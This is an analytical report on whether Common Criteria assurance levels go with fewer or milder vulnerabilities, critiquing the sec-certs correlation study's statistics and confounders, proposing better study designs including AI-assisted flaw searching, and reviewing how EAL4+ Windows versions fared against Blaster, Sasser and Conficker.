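A product without any CVEs has no average severity, so the correlations with severity leave out most certificates. The paper gives one sample size for both columns, but the severity sample must be much smaller. With 2,927 certificates, a correlation of −0.28 would have a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰, whereas the paper reports 4.24 × 10⁻⁵.

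The correlation and its p-value imply a sample of about 190 certificates. The usual test converts a correlation into a statistic, t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)), where n is the sample size. A one-sided p-value of 4.24 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a t of about −4.0, and solving for n with ρ = −0.28 gives about 190. The same calculation for AVA_VAN also gives about 190. These are estimates from rounded figures, not numbers that Janovsky and colleagues report.

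If the 190 products were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the EAL correlation would run from about −0.41 to −0.14. The true uncertainty is larger because vendors often certify successive versions of one product, which share code and therefore CVEs. Ten certificates for versions of the same firewall provide less information than ten for unrelated firewalls.

An average severity score can also hide the most severe vulnerabilities. Suppose an EAL2 product has a single CVE with a score of 8.0. An EAL4 product has fifty, ten scoring 9.8 and forty scoring 5.5, for an average of about 6.4. The EAL4 product's vulnerabilities are milder on average, although it has ten critical flaws and the EAL2 product has none.

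The project's published code, sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, also calculates a correlation with each product's worst score, but removes it before saving the table of results. The worst score has its own drawback, because a product with more CVEs is more likely to have a very severe one. The correlation would still have helped readers who want to know whether higher levels prevent critical flaws.

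The severity finding is still the study's best evidence that higher levels go with better security. It does not depend on products that the program failed to match, and it appears for the EAL and for six different requirements. But those grades rise together, so these results are one pattern observed several times. The products also differ in type and popularity, and the study did not adjust for these differences.

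### Flaw remediation and the one-sided test

Flaw remediation is the only requirement in the table with positive correlations. Products whose vendors faced more demanding checks of how they handle flaws had slightly more CVEs (+0.06) and slightly more severe ones (+0.14). Janovsky and colleagues nevertheless write that they found no positive association.

The reason may be that they chose a one-sided test, which could detect only negative correlations. In such a test, a positive correlation pushes the p-value towards 1, which looks like an ordinary non-significant result. For flaw remediation and the number of CVEs, the p-value was 0.994. A one-sided test for a positive correlation would have given about 0.006, which is below the researchers' significance limit. A two-sided test, which allows for both directions, would have given about 0.012, just above the limit. For severity, the two-sided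 value would be about 0.10, so that correlation could easily be due to chance.

For FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the sec-certs project's *Vulnerability analysis* code also tests only whether higher levels go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

Flaw remediation could correlate positively with the number of public vulnerabilities without harming security, because vendors with good procedures may disclose more of them. They accept reports from researchers, publish fixes and request CVE numbers, while other vendors may correct flaws silently or not at all. If that is the explanation, the number of CVEs partly measures openness, which makes it a poor measure of security for all the other requirements too.

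### What leaving out smart cards does

The correlations exclude chips and smart cards. Janovsky and colleagues found only two vulnerabilities in this category: ROCA, which affected 16 certificates, and one demonstrated on Google's Titan security key, which affected 7. They concluded that the smart card industry does not use the CVE system as its main way of reporting flaws. The exclusion was sensible, because adding many products with high assurance levels and almost no CVEs could have produced a strong negative correlation that mostly reflected how the industry reports flaws.

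Excluding chips and smart cards removes much of the upper end of the scale, because these are the products that most often reach EAL5 and above. They account for 32.8% of all certificates ever issued, according to the project's Common Criteria statistics page. The study therefore mainly compares products at EAL1 to EAL4+ and provides little evidence on whether EAL5 or EAL6 is better than EAL4, the comparison a buyer of secure chips would need.

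### An earlier count by hand

*A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014) checked certified operating systems and databases against the NVD by hand. It covered only EAL4+ products, so its figures cannot show whether a higher level is better than a lower one. It compared products under a maintenance agreement with products without one. Such an agreement lets a vendor make small changes to a certified product and have only those changes assessed.

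| Product type, all at EAL4+ | Under maintenance | Share with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | Yes | 22% |
| Databases | Yes | 25% |
| Databases | No | 85% |

The two groups of databases had the same EAL but very different shares with known vulnerabilities, so something else must account for the gap. Maintenance may help by getting patches to customers sooner. But maintained products may also have newer version numbers, and researchers have had less time to report flaws against those.

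Kaluvuri and colleagues do not say how many products these percentages are based on, but the numbers are probably small. Their chart of databases certified at EAL4 or EAL4+ under version 3.1 of the standard has only 13 entries, several of them editions of the same Oracle database. In a group of that size, one product changes the result by about eight percentage points. The researchers also state that they do not know whether the vulnerabilities affected the certified configurations.

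The same chart shows that database products certified at the same level claimed different numbers of security functions, sometimes even when they followed the same Protection Profile. On average across product categories, only 14% of products followed any profile. Evaluators therefore examined different things even within EAL4+.

Janovsky and colleagues later read 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three CVEs that had been public before the product was certified. In several, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the Target of Evaluation, with the reasons given in an unpublished report. Maintenance therefore does not guarantee a prompt fix, which is another reason not to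 attribute the whole gap between 25% and 85% to maintenance.

The manual count also suggests how much the automatic matching misses. Janovsky and colleagues write that the share of certificates with a CVE was about the same in every category except smart cards, roughly one in ten as estimated from their totals. Almost a decade earlier, Kaluvuri and colleagues checked by hand and found vulnerabilities in at least 22% of each group. The samples differ, since EAL4+ operating systems and databases include some of the most closely studied software in the world, but the gap is consistent with the warning that the automatic counts are a lower bound.

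Another limit of both studies is that they attribute a CVE to a certified product even if the flaw lies in a part that the evaluators never examined. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. A flaw in the camera's network interface would count against the certificate, although the evaluators had probably not tested that interface. The researchers defend this choice by saying that most users expect a certificate to cover the whole product. That is reasonable for a buyer's purposes, but it means the studies do not measure how well evaluators examined what they were asked to examine.

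### Newer work and the state of the data

No newer study has repeated the comparison between assurance levels and CVEs. The sec-certs project's publication list, *Research*, contains two later papers, the more recent from 2025, but they deal with how certified products refer to and depend on one another. Matyas and Svenda list the correlation of requirements with vulnerabilities among the project's functions in their March 2026 slides, *sec-certs*, but give no new figures. In October 2026, Patel still cites the study by Janovsky and colleagues as the quantitative record and makes no estimates of his own.

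CVE counts per certificate don't reflect how many other products depend on the certified one. Matyas and Svenda report that certified products with many dependents tend to have higher assurance levels. The ten most widely used components, mostly chips with cryptographic functions, are in 16% of all active certified smart cards. If one of them had a cryptographic flaw, about 70% of the products that depend on it would inherit the flaw. A single CVE in a high-level chip can therefore do more damage than many CVEs in an obscure EAL2 product.

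Anyone can rerun the analysis because the project publishes its code and regularly updates its data. But the NVD has become less complete since the original study. NIST (2026) reports that annual CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The agency added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, it has promptly added product lists and other details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. It moved the backlog of older CVEs into a "Not Scheduled" category.

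The matching program cannot link a CVE to a certified product if the record has no product list. A rerun on current data could therefore show fewer vulnerabilities in recently certified products simply because NIST has not processed the records. NIST gives priority to flaws that could have widespread effects, so the gaps are not random. It also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has provided one, so newer severity averages would combine the judgements of many organisations.

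NIST has always given priority to vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue, and none of them are in the backlog. A study that matched certificates to this catalogue would therefore have more complete records, and it would count exploited vulnerabilities rather than all reported ones. Neither Janovsky and colleagues nor Kaluvuri and colleagues tested whether attackers exploited products with higher assurance levels less often.

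## Why such comparisons can mislead, and what a better study needs

A vulnerability enters the public record only if a product contains a flaw, somebody looks for it and finds it, and somebody publishes it. A higher assurance level is meant to reduce the number of flaws, not to change how hard people look for them or what they publish.

A product's CVE count depends on how many flaws it has, multiplied by the share that researchers find and the share of those that become public. Suppose a firewall has 40 flaws, researchers find 10% of them, and three quarters of those become public. The firewall then has three CVEs. If researchers look harder and find 20%, it has six, although its code is the same.

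In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), Christey and Martin, who then maintained two of the main vulnerability databases, describe how much vulnerability counts depend on individual researchers. From 2012, two researchers studied a single product so intensively that its count jumped. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping the details private to give his new business an advantage. Neither change was evidence about the software's quality. Databases also count differently, and one may give a single identifier to ten flaws that another lists separately. Christey and Martin therefore object to using such counts to compare the security of competing products.

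### Product type

A confounder is a factor that is related to both things being compared and so distorts the relationship between them. Product type is a confounder here because some types of product are usually certified at higher levels than others, and some types have far more CVEs.

Suppose the assurance level has no effect, and that half of all operating systems and 5% of all chips have a CVE, whatever their level. If most of the operating systems have a low level and most of the chips a high one, a smaller share of the high-level products will still have a CVE.

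| Product type | Low-level products | Of these, with a CVE | High-level products | Of these, with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Chips | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| All products | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

The mix of products accounts for the whole difference in the bottom row, where the risk is about two thirds lower at the high level. There is no difference among operating systems alone or among chips alone, so a reader who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that a high level reduces the risk.

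Janovsky and colleagues avoided the largest distortion of this kind by leaving out smart cards, but an operating system and an office printer can still differ in the number and severity of their CVEs.

### Code size and popularity

Programmers have more opportunities to make mistakes in larger programs. The highest levels are practical only for products with a narrow function, which tend to be small, so differences in size make those levels look better than they are. Between EAL2 and EAL4, size may instead make EAL4 look worse than it is, because a large vendor can spread the cost of a deeper evaluation over more sales, and its products are often large too.

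Popular products attract more people who might find a flaw. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025) examined 381,993 PHP software packages. The 777 packages (about 0.2%) that had ever had a reported vulnerability were more popular on average by every measure in the study, including installations and the number of other packages that depend on them. They had also gone through more releases, which gives programmers more chances to introduce flaws. The evidence is mixed, however, because an earlier study of Java packages concluded that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security.

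Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt that the other 381,216 packages are free of security problems. Among certified products, popularity makes the benefit of evaluation look smaller than it is if better-known products tend to have higher assurance levels, and larger than it is if the high-level products are specialised devices that few people own.

### Researchers' attention

Two equally popular products can still receive very different scrutiny. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which researchers used five detection techniques and found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system that had 11 CVEs at the time.

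How closely people look for vulnerabilities also changes over time. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as AI systems became better at finding them. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code became several times more common. These flaws were already in the code, so the increase in reports doesn't mean the code got worse. A product whose certificate was valid during 2026 will therefore tend to have more CVEs than one whose certificate expired in 2022, whatever their assurance levels.

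Certification can lead researchers to study a product. Janovsky and colleagues recount that the researchers who attacked Google's Titan security key used public certification reports to find smart cards built on related chips. Breaking a product certified at a high level is also a more striking result. Both effects would make high levels look worse.

### Attackers' interest

Attackers choose targets partly by who uses them. Governments and banks often require certificates, and their systems are worth more effort to attack than an average company's. If these buyers also require higher levels, high-level products will face more capable attackers, which again hides any benefit of the higher level.

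Exploited vulnerabilities are also rare. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), the KEV catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, less than 0.75% of all published CVEs. At that rate, the 3,114 vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products would include about 23 exploited ones. The true number may be higher, since firewalls and operating systems are common targets, but the count at each assurance level would still be small.

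Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in 2% of low-level products and 1% of high-level ones. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 2,300 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only 1,273 products with current certificates have an EAL, so a study would have to include expired certificates or count attacks in more detail than the catalogue does, perhaps using the incident reports that EU law requires.

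### Disclosure habits

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, warns that a CVE count may reflect a vendor's policy more than a system's security. Even serious flaws can leave no public record. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source developers, who had fixed 75 but published advisories for only 65.

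If vendors of products with higher assurance levels disclose flaws more openly, their products will seem to have more vulnerabilities, relative to other products, than they really do. Openness also affects average severity, because some vendors report only their worst flaws. Suppose two products each have two flaws with a score of 9.0 and eight with a score of 5.0. If one vendor publishes all ten and the other publishes only the two worst, their average scores will be 5.8 and 9.0. Christey and Martin add that analysts often assume the worst when a disclosure gives few details, which further raises the scores of secretive vendors' flaws.

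Vendors whose products are certified at higher levels might report more of their minor flaws. This could produce the pattern in the sec-certs results, where higher levels were associated with less severe vulnerabilities but barely with fewer, even if the products themselves did not differ. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Vendors' choice of level

Vendors choose their own level, often for commercial reasons. Patel describes vendors who commit to a Protection Profile for market access before anyone has checked whether the product can meet it, and evaluation boundaries that reflect marketing pressure. A vendor may also choose EAL4 because it expects determined attackers, which could make EAL4 appear less effective than it is. A similar problem occurs in medicine when doctors give a stronger drug to sicker patients.

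Vendors' choice of level can also make the higher levels look more effective than they are. A company with experienced programmers and good documentation can reach EAL4 at less cost than a disorganised competitor. Its products would probably have had fewer flaws than the competitor's even at EAL2, but anyone who simply compares the levels would attribute the difference to the evaluation.

### How a real benefit can disappear

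Suppose now that higher assurance levels do reduce flaws, so that low-level firewalls ship with 20 exploitable flaws each and high-level firewalls with 10. Banks and ministries buy the high-level ones, so attackers search those harder and find 10% of their flaws, but only 5% of the flaws in the others. Attackers then find one flaw per product in both groups (20 × 5% and 10 × 10%), and a study would show no difference between the levels.

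If the bank had bought a low-level firewall instead, the same determined attackers would have found two flaws rather than one. The higher level therefore halved the bank's risk, but this doesn't appear in the data. If attackers found 15% of the flaws in high-level firewalls, those products would even look worse than the low-level ones, with an average of 1.5 flaws found in each.

A similar problem may have affected research on open-source software. The OpenSSF Scorecard rates projects from 0 to 10 on security practices, such as reviewing code before accepting it. Zahan and colleagues compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. Contrary to their expectation, each additional point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and the researchers suggested that heavy use might explain the result,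 but they had not controlled for it.

### What a better study would compare

A stronger study would start with a single product type, for example firewalls at EAL2 and EAL4. It would pair products with similar exposure, meaning they have a similar number of installed copies, have a similar share of those copies reachable from the internet, and were in use during the same years.

For each published flaw, two reviewers would then decide from the Security Target whether it lay inside the evaluated boundary and affected the evaluated configuration. Somebody would first have to remove the product's assurance level from the document so that the reviewers don't know it. Counting only these flaws measures how well the evaluation worked, but it also favours vendors who draw a very small boundary. Janovsky and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors do this instead of fixing potential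 vulnerabilities. The study should also report the size of the evaluated part and the number of flaws in the whole product.

A study could also compare successive versions of one product, because the vendor, the customers and much of the code stay the same. Suppose a vendor certifies version 5 of its firewall at EAL2 and version 6 at EAL4, and the number of flaws reported in the first two years after release falls from ten to six. A competitor that stayed at EAL2 shows what might have happened without the higher level. If its count fell from ten to eight over the same period, the higher level would account for two of the four flaws avoided, assuming the two vendors would otherwise have improved equally.

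That condition is doubtful if the first vendor chose EAL4 as part of a wider effort to improve its engineering. Changes that vendors did not choose would be more informative. The 2014 limit on mutual recognition and the American move away from levels might provide such changes, although the American scheme changed other requirements at the same time.

Even well-matched products may not have received the examination that their level suggests. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) checked the standard's reasoning rather than its results. They wrote out how each required piece of evidence is supposed to support the conclusion that a product is secure, then looked for gaps. They found 121 issues in the 2009 edition. For example, it required a "focused" or "methodical" vulnerability analysis without defining either word. They did not include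 the companion methodology, which fills some of the gaps.

If laboratories interpret such words differently, some EAL4 products will have received little more scrutiny than a thorough EAL2 evaluation provides, and any real difference between the levels will look smaller. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how many days evaluators spent on each product and which attacks they tried, but much of that information is in the unpublished technical reports.

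### The closest existing study

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025) comes closest to this design and also concerns open-source packages. Zahan and Williams again used the Scorecard, this time on 146,951 JavaScript packages, and accounted for each project's age, size, downloads, contributions and number of direct dependencies. They also used propensity score matching, which estimates from these characteristics how likely each package is to have a high score, then pairs packages with similar likelihoods but different actual scores.

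This time, packages with scores above the median had about two fewer open vulnerabilities than comparable packages below it. The change from the earlier result cannot be attributed to the matching alone, because the new study also counted vulnerabilities differently and included those in the components a package depends on. Part of the relationship may also be circular, since one of the checks in the Scorecard total is whether a project has open vulnerabilities.

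The results for repair time show that two reasonable ways of making such adjustments can give opposite answers from the same data. A regression that included the project characteristics linked better scores with faster repair of vulnerable components, but matching on the same characteristics linked them with slower repair. Neither method could adjust for unmeasured factors, which in a study of certified products would include the vendor's skill and the attackers' interest.

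### Whether removing flaws leaves fewer to find

Higher levels can reduce attacks only if evaluators remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Research on discovery rates gives some idea of how often that happens. Lbath and colleagues summarise earlier studies that found no clear decline in new vulnerabilities in mature software, but did find one in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Sustained searching seems able to reduce new vulnerabilities, but a few months in a laboratory may remove too small a share of the flaws to have a noticeable effect.

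Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities someone has found and kept secret are independently found by others each year. If the flaws that evaluators and attackers find overlap as little, most of the flaws a laboratory removes would have stayed undiscovered for years without the evaluation. The overlap is probably larger for the simple mistakes that evaluators look for first. It may also be growing, because attackers and defenders can now search with the same AI models.

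### Equal search effort with AI tools

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by searching every product themselves with the same tool and budget. Popularity and disclosure habits would then not affect how many flaws they find. Until recently this would have taken too much expert time, but *OpenAnt* (2026) reports examining eight software projects with an AI tool for $1,461, or about $183 each. At that price, searching 100 firewalls at each of two assurance levels would cost about $37,000, far less than one Common Criteria evaluation.

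Anthropic already runs a test of this kind. It gives a model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, then grades the worst crash the model causes on a five-step scale. Claude Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third step and none above it, while Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the program in ten cases. Anthropic uses the test to compare models, but the results could also be sorted by project to compare the software.

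A study of assurance levels would still need reviewers to confirm each flaw the tools report and rate its severity again, without knowing the product's level. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), a test on 24 open-source projects, both AI-based and traditional tools produced very high rates of false alarms. Project Glasswing did much better, but its severity ratings were less reliable. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and that severe. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a smaller set of 27 findings, in which the severity rating was wrong for 14 and too high for 13 of those.

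Researchers could also use two different tools to estimate how many flaws both missed. If one tool finds 40 real flaws in a product, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the tools have found 58 different flaws. The usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100, which suggests that both missed 42. Tools built on similar models tend to find the same flaws, which would make this estimate too low.

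The researchers would have to search the version that the laboratory certified, without later patches, and exclude flaws that the model's training data may have described. Access to source code is the largest obstacle. Many certified products are closed-source, and laboratories receive the code only from EAL4 upwards. If the tool had the source code of the EAL4 firewalls but not of the EAL2 ones, it would find more flaws in the better-examined products simply because it had their code. The vendors would have to supply the code at both levels, or the researchers would have to search only the compiled programs that customers receive.

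## Certified operating systems and their security record

Between 2002 and 2009, Microsoft had three generations of Windows evaluated at EAL4+. In the same years, the worms Blaster, Sasser and Conficker (programs that spread between computers without anyone opening a file) exploited flaws in Windows on a large scale. In all three cases, a certified version was vulnerable. The public documents are detailed enough to check this and, for Windows 2000, to check whether each flaw was in a component that the evaluation covered. Neither check was possible in the large statistical studies.

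### Windows 2000, Blaster and Sasser

Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, at EAL4 plus the highest grade of flaw remediation. Fontana (2002) reported in *Windows 2000 gains government-based security certification* that the process took nearly three years. With the certificate, US agencies could use the product in sensitive systems without a special waiver from the National Security Agency.

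The certificate applied to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one hotfix, a small update issued between service packs. The *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) lists eight Compaq and Dell computer models and excludes e-mail services, web applications, certificate services and firewall functions. SAIC, a US contractor, prepared this document for Microsoft and also ran the laboratory that evaluated the product. To match the evaluated system, a customer needed the hotfix and the prescribed settings, and had to do without the excluded services. According to eWeek, however, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Craig Mundie, told reporters that the company had spent millions of dollars on certification and that anyone running Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 had exactly the system that the laboratory evaluated.

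Nine months later, a Microsoft security bulletin (2003) described a flaw in DCOM, a part of Windows that lets programs on different computers communicate. DCOM did not properly check incoming messages, so a malformed message could overwrite memory and run the attacker's code with full control of the machine. The service was on by default, and an attacker needed only a network connection to it. Microsoft's patch was for Service Packs 2 to 4, which include the certified version, and the Security Target lists both DCOM and the program file that contains it inside the evaluated boundary. Blaster began exploiting the flaw in August 2003.

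In April 2004, Microsoft (2004) fixed a similar error in LSASS, the process that handles logins. An anonymous attacker on the network could use it to take over Windows 2000, again including Service Pack 3. CIRCL's *CVE-2003-0533* (2004), a vulnerability record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, traces the flaw to the file lsasrv.dll and names Sasser as the worm that used it. According to the Security Target, the same file handles logins, audit messages and local security policy, so it was central to the evaluation.

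Both flaws let an outsider gain access and act as an administrator, which the Security Target lists among the threats that Windows 2000 counters. They therefore count against the evaluation more directly than a flaw in an excluded e-mail service would, but they do not show that the laboratory broke the rules. EAL4 at the time required resistance only to attackers with low attack potential. A specialist research group had found the DCOM flaw, so exploiting it before it was published might well have required more than low attack potential.

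Microsoft released patches about four weeks before Blaster and two and a half weeks before Sasser. Customers who installed them were protected but were no longer running the exact certified version.

### XP, Server 2003 and Conficker

In December 2005, Microsoft (2005) announced EAL4+ certificates for Windows XP with Service Pack 2 and Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 1. The evaluation now covered the Windows Firewall. The certified versions included ten hotfixes for XP and four for Server 2003, according to the *Validation Report Microsoft Windows 2003 Server and XP Workstation* (2005) from NIAP, which runs the US scheme.

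NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Windows 2003 Server and XP Workstation* (2007) covers a second certification of the same versions, which added AVA_VLA.4, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis in the criteria then in force. This grade assumed an attacker with high attack potential, and the standard packages required it only at EAL6 and EAL7, so this case is a harder test of the assurance levels.

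Eighteen months later, Microsoft (2008) published an emergency fix for a flaw in the Server service, which shares files and printers over a network. On both certified systems, the flaw let anyone who could reach the service take complete control without logging in. Microsoft's *Security Research & Defense* (2008) reports that, before the fix, attackers had used the flaw in targeted attacks on fully patched XP and Server 2003 computers. Conficker began to spread through the same flaw in November 2008 and infected millions of machines. XP's firewall blocked connections to the service by default, but sharing files or printers required allowing them.

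The 2007 report offers a possible reason why the flaw survived two evaluations. Microsoft's tests covered every interface that enforced security, but checked only whether each one applied the access rules. They did not send erroneous or anomalous input, such as the malformed request that triggered the flaw in the Server service. SAIC's evaluators may have tried such input in their own penetration tests, but if they did, they missed this case.

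The report also identifies the certified versions by the same list of hotfixes as in 2005. That list lacks Microsoft's August 2006 fix for an earlier flaw in the Server service. A customer who installed exactly the listed software in April 2007 would have had a serious vulnerability that had been public for eight months.

### Newer versions with lower levels

Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 first passed an EAL1 evaluation under the Australian scheme, and Microsoft then confirmed that the American EAL4+ evaluation was still in progress. They received the EAL4+ certificate in September 2009, eleven months after the Server service bulletin, according to Microsoft's *Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 are Common Criteria Certified at EAL4+*. They therefore had at most an EAL1 certificate when Conficker appeared.

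The table compares the certified versions with newer ones that did not yet have an EAL4 certificate.

| Worm | Who could attack the EAL4+ version | Who could attack newer versions without EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, 2003 | Windows 2000: anyone on the network | XP and Server 2003: anyone on the network |
| Sasser, 2004 | Windows 2000: anyone on the network | XP: anyone on the network; Server 2003: only a local administrator |
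| Conficker, 2008 | XP and Server 2003: anyone on the network | Vista and Server 2008: only a user who had logged in |

In two of the three cases, a newer version with a lower level or no certificate was less exposed than the EAL4+ version. Vista and Server 2003 were less exposed because they were later designs with safer default settings, not because evaluation had added flaws to the older versions. But a buyer who compared only assurance levels in October 2008 would have chosen XP over Vista and been more exposed to Conficker.

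Three worms are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one, because people are more likely to remember flaws that attackers turned into worms than flaws that evaluators removed. SAIC's unpublished reports may describe many corrected flaws. The cases show that EAL4+ evaluation did not reliably keep severe, easily reached flaws out of Windows, but they do not show how many more there would have been without it.

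### A profile for friendly users

The best-known criticism of the Windows 2000 certificate appeared before any of the worms. In the 2002 essay *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that evaluators had taken great care to confirm that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

These requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which the National Security Agency published in 1999. CAPP is meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protection against accidental or casual breaches. It explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. Shapiro therefore advised ordinary users not to connect the computer to the internet or run e-mail, and to install software only if they trusted its developer completely. A higher EAL would only have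 given buyers more confidence that Windows met the same weak requirements.

NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) presents users slightly less favorably. It describes "a relatively benign environment" but adds that users may try to bypass the controls or exceed their permissions. It assumes that administrators are trustworthy and competent, and that every computer on the network is under the same management. The evaluation therefore considered attacks by dishonest employees but not by outsiders on the internet.

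Readers questioned whether CAPP was as weak as the essay claimed. One pointed out on a cryptography mailing list that the profile uses the phrase "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied that "moderate" should be read as "low". He wrote that the term dated from a time when computers were not routinely connected to the internet, and that people in the Common Criteria community tended to exaggerate the effectiveness of the levels so that assurance would not seem impossibly difficult.

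Two years later, the blogger Jarvis gave a longer reply in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004). He agreed that CAPP was not enough for a computer on the internet and noted that its requirements went back to American criteria from 1985. But he put the blame on buyers who compare products only by EAL, not on the standard, and said they should read the Security Target and check it against their own needs. *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), a Redmond Channel Partner column for people who work with Microsoft products, similarly said the certificate showed that Windows 2000 was securable, not that it was secure.

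Nobody in this exchange defended CAPP as suitable for the internet, and the Blaster and Sasser worms soon showed how much that limitation mattered. The worms are weaker evidence that a better profile would have stopped them, because they exploited programming errors in services with full control of the machine. A profile can require stricter separation between users, which might have limited the damage, but an error such as a missing length check remains until someone finds it, whatever security functions the profile lists.

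### How much code the evaluators read

Shapiro also argued that the laboratory had hardly looked for such errors. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation does not have to examine the software at all, and compared it to an accounting audit that checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. Microsoft (2002), however, had told customers that SAIC performs "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

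Jarvis showed that the essay was wrong about the rules. Evaluators at EAL4 must study a subset of the source code, and the Windows 2000 Security Target includes this requirement. The evaluators choose which parts to study, based partly on where the design is complex or ambiguous, and should extend the sample if they find something worrying. They also visit the vendor to check whether it follows its documented procedures.

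But a subset can be small. The NIAP report on XP and Server 2003 lists about 18 parts in the code sample, including the main file system, the network protocol driver and the login program. SAIC's Windows 2000 Security Target divides that operating system into 156 components. If XP had a similar number, the sample contained about one in nine. The list does not include the Server service, which Conficker later exploited, and the 2007 report names the same sample. The evaluators could therefore meet the source code requirement twice without examining that service's code.

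Microsoft's word "exhaustive" was therefore less accurate than the comparison with an audit. An auditor who checks one account in nine does check some of the numbers, but is likely to miss a single wrong entry.

Despite his criticism, Shapiro called the step from EAL3 to EAL4 significant in the mailing list discussion. He said that evaluators at EAL4 check whether the design documents address the requirements, while at EAL3 a systematic testing process is basically enough. His description understates EAL3, which also requires design evidence. He had a stake in the debate, because he was developing EROS, a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

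### Microsoft's own development process

Windows code improved mainly because Microsoft changed how it developed software, not because of certification. From 2002, the company trained its programmers in security, had them list possible attacks on each design, and ran automated checks on the code. It combined these practices in a process called the Security Development Lifecycle, and Vista was the first version of Windows to go through the whole process.

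Microsoft counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows XP's first year after release and 66 in Vista's, a drop of 45%. XP had no Common Criteria certificate during its first year, and Vista had no EAL4+ certificate during its first year, so completing an evaluation at a higher level cannot explain the drop. Preparing for an evaluation might have contributed to it. Many companies also delayed moving to Vista, which gave researchers and criminals less reason to study it. However, far more people were looking for flaws in Windows in 2007 than in 2002, which should have raised Vista's count.

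The worms provide more specific evidence, because the changes that made the newer versions safer can be identified. According to Microsoft's *Why Sasser did not infect Windows Server 2003*, the flaw was in logging code behind an interface for an administrative tool. On Windows 2000 and XP, anyone on the network could use this interface. Microsoft's developers restricted it to local administrators in Server 2003, without knowing about the flaw. The company calls this attack surface reduction. Its reasoning is that programmers will always make some mistakes, and limiting who can reach the code limits who can exploit them.

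The patch for Sasser removed the vulnerable code from XP and from the desktop edition of Windows 2000, which Microsoft said did not need the interface. The evaluators of Windows 2000 had no reason to ask for this, because their task was to check that the interfaces enforced the claimed security rules, not to decide which ones the product needed.

Vista's advantage against Conficker was similar. Its Server service still contained the error, but an attacker had to log in before reaching it. Microsoft's *More detail about MS08-067, the out-of-band netapi32.dll security update* (2008) also cites two memory protections in Vista. One places programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker does not know where to find the code an exploit needs. The other stops the processor from running data as code.

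The development process missed this flaw, as the evaluators had. When the fix came out, *MS08-067 Released* (Budd, 2008) referred customers to an account by Budd's colleague Michael Howard of the flaw in relation to the Security Development Lifecycle. Howard admitted that Microsoft's fuzz tests, which send large amounts of malformed input to a program, should have caught the flaw but did not. The process still helped by limiting the consequences of the mistake. In the cases of Sasser and Conficker, this did more for customers than the EAL4+ certificates did.

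### Other systems at EAL4+

Like Windows, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, IBM's Unix system AIX and its mainframe system z/OS have all held EAL4+ certificates. Their security records differ considerably from that of Windows, mostly for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. This suggests that the level does not largely determine how a system fares.

Red Hat announced the EAL4+ certificate for version 7.1 of its Linux system on 26 October 2016. A week earlier, developers had disclosed Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for nine years and that attackers were already using. It affected version 7.1 and let any logged-in user write to files they were only allowed to read, and so become an administrator. The central claim of a certified operating system is that it keeps users within their permissions, and Dirty COW broke that claim even assuming a well-managed network.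 But an attacker needed an account on the machine, so Dirty COW, unlike Blaster, could not spread on its own.

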